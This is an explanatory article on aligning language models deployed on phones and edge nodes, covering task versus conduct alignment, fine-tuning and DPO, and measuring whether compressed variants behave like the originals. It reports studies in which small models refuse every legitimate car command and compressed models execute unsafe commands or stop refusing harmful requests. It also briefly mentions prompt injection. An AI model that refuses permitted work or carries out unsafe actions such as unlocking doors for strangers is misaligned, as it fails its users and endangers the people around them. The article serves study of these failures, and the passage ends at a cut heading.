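# Aligning language models that run on local devices and across edge nodes

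## Running language models on devices and across edge nodes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Others run on phones, laptops, cars, home hubs and small servers near the user. *On-Device Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) dates serious experiments with such devices to 2023, when several developers released models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

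A developer usually trains and tests one version of a model and then alters it to fit the hardware, by storing its numbers less precisely, removing parts of it or spreading it over several machines. Alignment means making a model act as the people responsible for it intend, for instance by following instructions and declining dangerous requests. Developers do much of this work before altering the model, so its effects may not survive the changes.

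### Computers in the surroundings

Pervasive computing builds computers and communication into ordinary surroundings, so that people can use them without focusing on a machine. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) contrasts it with mobile computing, which gave people access to information wherever they went. Pervasive computing aims to be constantly present in sensors, appliances, vehicles and buildings.

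A home assistant might read temperature, motion and door sensors and control the heating and locks. When someone says "I'm off to bed", software turns the speech into text, adds the latest sensor readings and a list of permitted commands, and passes it all to a language model. The model outputs commands as text, perhaps one to lower the heating to 17 degrees and another to lock the back door, and ordinary software carries them out. Researchers call such a system an agent because it takes in the state of its environment and acts on it. Its mistakes have physical effects, such as an unlocked door or a cold house, and its inputs are a fairly complete record of who is at home and when.

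The model behind the assistant could run in the cloud, at the edge or somewhere in between. The cloud is a shared pool of servers and storage that users reach on demand over a network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition Molinari and Ciravegna follow, defines the edge as the layer of end devices, such as sensors and phones. It calls the layer between the edge and the cloud "fog", which is made up of gateways, routers and small local servers. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts base stations and on-premises servers at the edge and treats the user's own device separately. The term "edge node" avoids this disagreement because it covers any computer near the user, whether a phone, a home hub, a gateway or a small local server.

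Cloud servers can hold far larger models than any of these, but each request has to cross the network, which adds delay and sends the household's data to an outside company. One smart-home system in Molinari and Ciravegna's survey relies on two older cloud models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, for its reasoning, so the house has no language model if its internet connection fails.

### How a model produces text

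A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes those lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, which make up nearly all of the model's parameters, and mixes in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with each request, so in the home assistant they carry traces of the sensor readings.

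After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens produced so far, the model computes

P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token. Software then picks one. Always choosing the most probable token is greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero; drawing at random according to the probabilities gives more varied text. The chosen token joins the input and the calculation runs again, so a different token early in an answer changes the input to every later step.

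To run a language model, a machine first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). To avoid repeating earlier calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every past token in every layer. This key-value cache grows as the conversation gets longer.

The weights get their values in two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, a developer runs the model over vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Pre-training gives the model its command of language and much of its factual knowledge, but does not make it reliably do what a user asks.

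In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers and judgments about which of several answers is better. From these, the model learns to follow instructions, keep to a format such as the assistant's list of commands, and refuse some requests.

Both stages change the same weights. A model's refusals are not stored separately, so an engineer cannot leave them alone while shrinking the rest of the model.

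### Memory and energy

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 28 GB at 32 bits, 14 GB at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different figures of about 13 GB at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit figure is probably in binary gigabytes, since 14 billion bytes is about 13 of them. The higher 4-bit figure is to be expected because practical 4-bit formats keep some weights at higher precision.

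Besides its weights, a model needs memory to cache the conversation. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and every token adds a key and a value, each 4,096 numbers long, to the cache for each layer. At 2 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. With 4-bit weights, the total would be 5.6 GB.

Phones have little memory for language models. *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported that phones at the time had 6 to 12 GB of working memory and argued that a single app should use no more than a tenth of it, so it recommended models with fewer than a billion parameters. Products have since well exceeded that limit. One likely reason is that phone makers now supply a single model as part of the operating system and let many apps share it.

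Speed is another constraint. To produce each token, the processor has to read essentially all the weights of an ordinary model from memory, so a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading 3.5 GB per token, or 35 GB a second at ten tokens a second. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, all at 4 bits, on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, using a short summarization task with at most 100 tokens of output. All eight ran, but those of 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds per answer, and the researchers judged models of up to about 3 billion practical for interactive use. In preliminary tests on cheaper phones, the models did not run reliably.

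The commonly cited energy figure is 0.1 joules per token for each billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues took from earlier hardware research. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would use about 0.7 joules per token. Generating ten tokens a second would draw about 7 watts, enough to empty an iPhone battery of about 50,000 joules in just under two hours.

Measured energy use is higher than the rule of thumb predicts. After subtracting the phone's idle power, Ehsani and colleagues recorded more than 300 joules per run for the 9-billion-parameter model and about 50 for the smallest. Including the energy used to process the prompt, that is roughly 3 and 0.5 joules per generated token, compared with predictions of 0.9 and 0.05. However, their tests used only the phone's general-purpose processor. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), most commercial on-device systems run on a neural processing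 unit, a chip for this kind of arithmetic that uses less energy than a graphics processor. So 0.7 joules per token may be a reasonable planning figure for phones with specialised hardware, but it is too low for phones without it.

Developers therefore compress models, mainly in three ways. Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that they can be stored with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. The reference model is the version that the developer trained and tested before any such change, and a variant is any version derived from it by compressing, splitting, adapting or running it differently. Chen and colleagues caution that compression can change what a model generates, and that it often harms some abilities more than others, with factual accuracy and multi-step reasoning typically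 more sensitive than the rest.

### Where the model runs

Local deployment means running the whole model on the user's device. Distributed deployment means running a model, or several cooperating models, across more than one machine. The two arrangements differ in who holds the weights, where the user's data goes and what happens when the connection fails.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the user's data | What happens offline |
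|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on the device | The user's device holds a complete copy | Only the device, unless an app forwards the data | The model keeps working; services that need the internet do not |
| One model split across nodes | Each node holds some of the weights | The node that takes the request receives the text; the others usually receive activations | Work continues if every needed node is on the local network, and otherwise stops |
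| Small local model with a large remote one | The device holds the small model; the remote operator holds the large one | The device, and the remote operator for whatever the device sends | The small model can work alone, usually with weaker answers |
| Several cooperating models | Each node holds a complete model of its own | Every node that receives the request or another node's draft | The nodes still in reach can answer without the rest |

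In the home-assistant example, local deployment would put a compressed model on the hub in the hallway. The sensor readings would not have to leave the house, and the assistant could still interpret "I'm off to bed" during an internet outage. However, it could not operate a lock that accepts commands only through its maker's website until the connection returned.

Splitting a model across machines, called partitioning, makes sense when no single machine in the house has enough memory. The hub could run the first layers and pass the activations to a desktop computer, which would run the rest. EdgeShard, a system that Molinari and Ciravegna describe, chooses the devices and divides the model among them according to their computing power, memory and network links. It can run a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights alone would take up 140 GB at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues distinguish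 horizontal splits, among neighbouring devices, from vertical ones, which extend to an edge server or the cloud. One vertical design keeps the first and last layers on the user's device and puts most of the layers between them in the cloud. This design can serve a very large model, but it needs the connection for every token.

A small and a large model can divide the work by request or by token. If they divide it by request, the small model might handle "turn the heating down" locally and pass on a question about the cheapest heating schedule for the winter. In speculative decoding, which works by token, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or replaces them. Several models can also cooperate on an answer. For example, the hub, a laptop and a phone might each write a draft, and one of them then combines the drafts or selects the best. Molinari and Ciravegna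 describe a system like this, Distributed Mixture-of-Agents, that works without a central server.

Real systems mix these forms. A whole model can also run on a shared server nearby, in an apartment block or at a base station, and serve many households. This keeps the network path short, but the server's operator receives every household's requests.

Privacy, lower delay and offline use are reasons to keep the model close to the user, but battery life is often a reason to run it remotely. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which fetching text from a remote server usually used less of the device's energy than generating the same text locally.

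### Models on phones and computers in 2026

By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the models that the large platform companies ship on devices are about that size.

Apple introduced its third generation of models in June 2026, including two that run on its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, which would take up 10 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so the device keeps the full set in flash storage. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects which groups of weights to load into working memory, and between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Three larger models handle heavier requests on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this service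 does not store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple.

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano, which Google (2026) reported in April was available on more than 140 million devices. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) said that the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would build on two small models from Google's open Gemma 4 family and reach phones later in the year. The preview runs on specialised chips in phones that have them and on the general-purpose processor in others. In August, Boone and Rathi (2026) presented the Pixel 11 phones in *The Pixel 11 series*. These phones run the latest Gemini Nano on Google's Tensor G6 chip.

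On personal computers, Microsoft (2026) has built the 4-billion-parameter model Phi-4-mini into its Edge browser, where websites can use it. In June, Microsoft released a preview of a smaller model, Aion-1.0-Instruct, that also runs on machines without a graphics processor. Windows has a separate local model, Phi Silica. Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* states that the model runs entirely on the PC and keeps prompts and responses there.

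According to Apple, the company pre-trained and then post-trained each model before optimising it for its target hardware and compressing it substantially. Apple reports that the models kept high accuracy on tasks, but this does not show whether they still refuse the same requests.

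## Alignment to a task and alignment to acceptable conduct

Molinari and Ciravegna call for research on how to align language models in "local and distributed pervasive environments". They use "alignment" to mean further training that fits a model to its domain, so that it makes fewer errors and invents fewer answers. They want this because an agent that operates phone apps often fails on apps missing from its pre-training data, and the smaller models that fit on devices already perform worse than larger ones.

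Alignment researchers usually mean something else by "alignment." Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges may still be aligned. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship among the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and classifies a system as misaligned if it lets its user dominate others.

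In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call "alignment" an "empty signifier", a term that each group fills with its own meaning. They distinguish between the knowledge, skills and behaviours that alignment can give a model. In their scheme, setting a thermostat would be a skill and respecting social norms would be a behaviour. But the position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) uses "behavioral alignment" to mean producing output in the exact format that other software expects.

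Task alignment means training a model to do its job accurately. Conduct alignment means training it to act on the intentions and interests of its users and other people, which includes refusing some requests. A developer who reports that a device model is aligned may have trained it only for its task.

Molinari and Ciravegna list three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and federated learning, which trains a shared model from updates computed on many devices. Either of the first two can align a model to a task or to acceptable conduct.

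### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects pairs of an input *x* and a target answer *y*. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the target more probable, by maximising the sum, over all pairs and all positions *t* in each target, of

log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

For the home assistant, *x* could be "turn the heating down to 17" together with a list of devices, and *y* the matching command. If the command has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum for this pair is about −3.5. If each probability rises to 0.9, the sum rises to about −0.5.

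People can write the targets, or a larger model can generate them for people to check. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights.

One project in Molinari and Ciravegna's survey fine-tuned models to write daily schedules for a simulated smart home. Free-form replies had been crashing the simulator, so the training taught the models a fixed format, and the simulation's stability and efficiency improved by 4.3%. This was only task alignment. The same formula would work equally well for acceptable conduct, for example if *x* were a stranger's request to unlock the door and *y* a reply asking for the owner's confirmation.

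The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 170,000 instructions for simulated homes. Many were invalid, such as a command to an air purifier in a room without one, and the correct output for these was an error message. Without examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B carried out 30.4% of valid single-device commands correctly and caught none of the invalid ones. Llama 3 8B carried out 47.1% of the valid commands correctly and caught 0.6% of the invalid ones.

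The researchers then fine-tuned the Qwen model on a training set with roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid single-device commands, and it scored above 80% on both. They did not train a version on valid commands alone, so it is unclear how much the invalid examples contributed. The result also does not amount to conduct alignment, because the model can use the device list to detect that an air purifier is missing, but not to determine whether a visitor may open the door.

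### Direct preference optimization

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an ideal one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train directly on such judgments. The procedure normally starts with a supervised fine-tuned model, which generates two answers to each prompt *x*. People then mark one as preferred (*y*⁺) and the other as rejected (*y*⁻).

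The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, P₀, and trains a second copy, P, to minimise the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log [P(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [P(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

Each ratio compares an answer's current probability with its probability before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to its starting point. P₀, which Rafailov and colleagues call the reference model, is the model at an intermediate stage of training, not the finished version that a developer tests before compressing it.

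The formula comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method assumes that every answer has a hidden reward *r*, and that the probability of people preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. It trains a separate model to estimate the reward, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from P₀. The ideal result of this process, P*, satisfies

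*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [P*(*y* | *x*) / P₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*),

where Z(*x*) depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, Z(*x*) cancels. What remains has the same form as the expression inside σ in the loss, so the developer can train the language model without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage.

Suppose an unrecognised voice asks the home assistant to unlock the door. The starting model gives a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, asking for the owner's confirmation, and 0.6 to the unlock command. Before training, the ratio of the current model's probability to the starting model's is 1 for both answers, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.626.

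Molinari and Ciravegna's survey misprints this formula with two identical terms inside σ. The terms cancel, so the loss would be 0.693 for any model, and training would not change the model.

The survey illustrates the method with ReachAgent, which operates phone apps. Its developers ranked sequences of actions by how well they completed a task, with the ideal route first, then longer, incomplete and invalid routes. The model learned to prefer efficient routes, but the ranking did not cover whether the agent should carry out the task at all. In the example of the stranger at the door, the unlock command would rank first by task completion and last by conduct. The loss would work with either ranking, so the developer has to choose the standard before anyone labels the pairs.

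### Correct operation and proper refusal

A home assistant can be well aligned to its task but badly aligned in its conduct. For example, it might operate every device correctly but unlock the front door for any voice. An assistant with the opposite problem might ask for confirmation when it should, but misread the thermostat and heat the bedroom to 27 degrees. That error could still hurt someone, such as a baby in the room, so good conduct alone does not make an assistant safe.

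Something outside the model may also have caused the door failure. If the software passes on the words but not who spoke them, the model cannot tell the owner from a burglar, however well its developer trained it. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI system. In practice, researchers give a model the relevant facts and check what it decides.

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, did this for voice commands in cars. Each of their 202 written scenarios gave a command, the speaker's role, whether the system had authenticated the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available functions. A model could execute the command, refuse it, ask for clarification, require confirmation, leave the action to the driver, start an emergency response or report that no suitable function existed. For example, when a passenger in a parked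 car says "Unlock all doors", the correct decision is to require confirmation. All the models received the same detailed rules.

| Model | Correct decisions (202 scenarios) | Executed when it should not (161 scenarios) | Refused when it should execute (41 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, local | 40.1% | 3.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local | 61.4% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, remote | 83.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
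| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, remote | 89.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, remote | 88.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Of the two local models, the larger made more correct decisions overall, but it wrongly executed 22 commands, compared with 6 for the smaller. The smaller model's figure was lower partly because it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. When Afroze and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with general safety advice, the smaller model wrongly executed no commands but refused all 41, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only dangerous actions.

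Compression may have contributed. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, and the graphics card in the test had 6 GB, so the researchers probably ran a quantized version. They did not compare it with the full-precision model, so their results cannot separate the effect of compression from the limits of the original model.

### The case for task alignment alone

A developer might argue that a narrow model on a household device needs only task alignment because it can call only a few functions, is not capable enough to do serious harm, and serves a single owner who has agreed to use it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* supports part of this argument. According to the paper, an agent's prompts and tools restrict a language model to a small part of its skills, so a small model fine-tuned for those prompts should be enough. The paper addresses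 ability and cost, and does not claim that such a model can do without refusals.

On some devices, a model's narrow function limits the harm it can do. If a model can only set a thermostat between 16 and 22 degrees, no prompt can make it open a door. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) relies on a similar limit. It describes an agent whose tools were all written by hand to reduce the harm from invented commands and from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model processes. The test home also excluded critical devices. This protection comes from the software around the model, and it weakens once someone connects a device such as a lock.

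Limiting a model to a short list of functions also does not limit its input. A home microphone picks up television dialogue, phone calls and arguments as well as commands. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) staged such situations in 17 video clips, of which 14 called for no action and 3 for a real response. A model given only the images took no wrong actions. When the researchers added automatic speech transcripts and a short description of the scene, it acted wrongly in 4 of the 14 clips. Neither version took any of the three required actions, one of which was raising an alert after a real fall. The rates mean little with so few clips, all acted out by researchers, but the errors arose even though the model had only one proposed action to judge in each clip.

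A small model's limited capability is a better safeguard against some harms than others. Such a model is probably less useful to someone planning an attack, but it needs only one short command to open a door. Less capable models may also be worse at recognising when to hold back. In the car test, 20 scenarios required confirmation. Llama 3.2 3B got none of them right, Llama 3.1 8B got 9 and GPT-4o got 16. Christiano allows that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a system of very low capability is aligned. That may be true of a model that cannot tell when to ask for confirmation, but it is then a reason not to let the model control a lock.

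Few homes fit the assumption of a single consenting owner. Children, guests, carers and repair workers come within range of the sensors, and the person who installed the system cannot consent for all of them. Two residents may also want different things. In one of Zhang and colleagues' clips, the occupants were in conflict, and the right decision was to ask or do nothing. Even an owner who lives alone could ask the assistant to lock a visitor in or report on a neighbour's movements. In a talk at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the operation of AI systems needs to be justified to the people their actions affect. Those people clearly include a visitor locked in a house.

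A home assistant that controls a lock therefore needs more than task alignment. Its developer can train the model in acceptable conduct, add checks such as a guard model that blocks bad commands, or do both. These measures are still needed when the developer starts from a general model that already refuses harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless household commands can weaken those refusals.

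## What it means for two versions of a model to behave alike

Suppose a developer tests the home assistant's model at full precision, then ships a compressed copy. The test results apply to the copy only to the extent that it behaves like the original. Behavioural consistency is how closely a variant's behaviour matches the reference model's on the same inputs, where a match can mean anything from producing identical text to obeying the same rules.

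### A ladder of sameness

The levels below run from strict to loose. Each example meets its own level but not the one above it.

| Level | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character of the output | Both versions reply "Good night" |
| Identical probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | Both draw at random from the same probabilities, but one replies "Good night" and the other "Sleep well" |
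| Same decisions | The action chosen on each input | Both lock the back door, but one gave that command a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6 |
| Same average rates | The share of inputs on which the model is right, or refuses | Both refuse 10 of 100 requests, but not the same ten |
| Same policy | Obedience to the same written rules | The rules allow refusing a stranger or asking the owner; one version refuses 30 strangers and the other 10 |

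Two models that match at one level do not always match at another. Under greedy decoding, they can write identical text on every tested prompt while giving their chosen tokens different probabilities. Two models can also have equal rates of a behavior, such as refusal, without both behaving acceptably. For example, two assistants might each refuse ten requests, but one refuses strangers while the other refuses the owner.

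An auditor who cannot see a model's probabilities can still compare many outputs from both versions. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this comparison as a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such tests from checks that use the same random seed for both versions.

At the loosest level, whether two versions behave alike depends largely on how precise the policy is. A rule such as "protect the household" could let two assistants treat the same visitor in opposite ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios with conflicting values, drawn from a set of more than 300,000, and found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' written specifications. Violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios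 where the models disagreed strongly.

### Variation in an unchanged model

Identical text is a hard standard to meet, because even the same model can produce different text on different hardware or software, which may add numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one is more probable, and this can change the rest of the answer.

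In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command. In the second run, 1.3% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Random sampling adds more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. A single run matched the majority verdict (refused or not) only 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. Failures can also occur under greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% for a small Gemma model at temperature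 zero.

A developer should compare two runs of the reference model before comparing it with a variant. If a rerun changes 1.3% of answers, a variant that changes 1.5% differs from the reference only slightly more than a rerun does.

### From probabilities to decisions

Two common measures compare the reference model's next-token probabilities, *p*, with the variant's, *q*, after the same preceding text. Both are sums over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

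KL divergence = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

total variation = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

Researchers can compare the next-token probabilities of two versions of a model using total variation and the flip rate. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, averaged over many positions in a text. The flip rate is the share of positions at which the most probable token changes. Both are zero when the probabilities match.

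Suppose the reference model gives "lock" a probability of 0.6 and "ask" 0.4, while the variant gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The total variation is 0.15, the KL divergence is 0.045, and the decision changes from "lock" to "ask". If the probabilities instead move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20, the total variation is again 0.15 and the KL divergence is 0.094, about twice as high, but the decision is still "lock".

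Neither measure shows whether the decision changes on a single input, but total variation averaged over many inputs is a good guide to how often it changes. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The median ratio of this flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

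KL divergence was less dependable than total variation. A small disturbance changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The rate of top-token flips therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts. When Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies measured on different models and texts, with flip rates at least 10% apart, KL divergence misranked 11% of the pairs and total variation misranked 1%.

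These flip rates exclude the later effects of a changed token, because both models received the same preceding text at every position. The link between total variation and flips may depend on the kind of compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of models that choose from a fixed list of options, found total variation a useful guide to flips after rounding but a poor one after parts of a model were deleted.

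### Equal accuracy, different answers

To compare whole answers, researchers often count those that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed this version of the flip rate for judging compressed models. The rate omits changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the paper's multiple-choice figures by a further 20–40%.

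Suppose the reference model and a variant each answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both are right on *a* of them. Each is then right on 750 − *a* questions that the other gets wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 1,000 − *a* − 2(750 − *a*) = *a* − 500. None of these counts can be negative, so *a* lies between 500 and 750.

| Both right | Only the reference model right | Only the variant right | Both wrong | Changed between right and wrong |
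|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 700 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 |

Two versions of a model can each score 75% on a 1,000-question test and still differ on up to 500 answers. Even if both get the same 750 questions right, they may give different wrong answers to the other 250.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used public test records to compare compressed models with their originals on particular tasks. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

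Gains and losses in correct answers tend to cancel because wrong answers are often near-ties between the model's top two options. Dutta and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's top two options on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were 0.76 apart on average when it answered correctly and 0.43 apart when it answered wrongly. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers become right to offset most of the losses.

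A model can also start refusing safe requests while it stops refusing some unsafe ones. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored the key-value cache of Yi-9B, an open model, at 2 bits. The model then refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Combining both kinds of request into one refusal rate would let the new refusals offset the lost ones. Accuracy cannot replace a refusal test either, as the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) suggests.

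### Two studies of compressed copies

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, July 2026) defines "correctness agreement" as the share of questions that both versions answer correctly. If both versions have accuracy α, this share is at most α and at least the larger of 0 and 2α − 1. Two unrelated models with 75% accuracy would both answer about 563 of 1,000 questions correctly by chance. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the two versions agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

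Researchers compressed four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters into eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Vicuna 7B scored 52% both before compression and at 6 bits. The correctness agreement between the two versions was only 0.294 and the kappa was 0.106, so about 45% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, each Winogrande question has two options, so a score of 52% is little better than guessing.

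Other results from Rababah and colleagues suggest that something besides compression differed. On ARC, a school science test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, then stayed at about that level down to 3 bits. Vicuna rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. When Kübler and colleagues stored the weights of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, they measured an accuracy loss of only 0.1 points and a flip rate of 4.5%. Perhaps Rababah and colleagues ran or scored the original models differently from the compressed ones.

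The paper also equates its highest agreement score, 0.682 for Mistral 7B on ARC, with a flip rate of 31.8%. But the 31.8% includes questions that both versions got wrong. The paper's own accuracy figures imply a flip rate of about 15%.

In a cleaner comparison published in November, *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated simple rounding in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B and tested each copy on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. For the smaller model, the 8-bit copy's answers differed from the 16-bit original's on 5.0% of questions. The 6-bit copy's answers differed from the 8-bit copy's on 15.8%, although the 6-bit copy's accuracy was 49.8% and the 8-bit copy's was 49.5%. At 4 bits, about half the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%. For the larger model, 9.8% of answers changed at 6 bits, again with no loss of accuracy.

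Khan and T tested whether disagreement between two copies could flag wrong answers, so that a device could decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. For the smaller model, disagreement scored 0.684. Entropy, which measures how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its probability over the options, scored 0.682 without a second copy. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options reordered scored 0.732.

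A model giving the same answer at two precisions is weak evidence that the answer is right. The flip rates are probably higher than users would see, since the models are very small and the rounding was cruder than in common formats.

### Testing for equivalence

If a developer finds no significant difference between two versions, the test may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small enough not to matter. The developer first declares a margin *m*, the largest difference that would not matter. One statistical test has to rule out that the variant is worse by *m* or more, and another that it is better by *m* or more. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −*m* and +*m*. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) combines this method with a check for identical output. Singh audited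 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin declared in advance.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the versions disagree. If *d* is the share of questions on which only one version is right, Singh's formula is

*n* = *d* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / *m*]².

With 10% disagreement and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 1,546 questions. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many. Singh intends the formula to give two equally accurate versions an 80% chance of passing, but the chance is only about 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed and each fails 20% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement for the 2-point margin to about 2,140 questions.

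Passing this test shows that two versions have similar average accuracy, but they may still answer individual questions differently. Researchers disagree about whether the changes that cancel out matter. Kübler and colleagues test only whether losses (right answers that become wrong) outnumber gains (wrong answers that become right). They use McNemar's test, which calculates how likely the observed split would be if each flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Among 100 flips, an even split is no evidence of harm, while 65 or more losses would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Two of their 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B each flipped about 9% of answers, but only the one with a compressed cache had a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

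Dutta and colleagues count flips in both directions, wrong to right as well as right to wrong, as departures, because a compressed model should be able to replace the original without users noticing. For general knowledge questions, a developer may need only the net loss. For a door lock, the developer has to count the losses separately, because a newly correct refusal does not make up for newly unlocking the door when it should stay locked.

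### What 300 clean trials show

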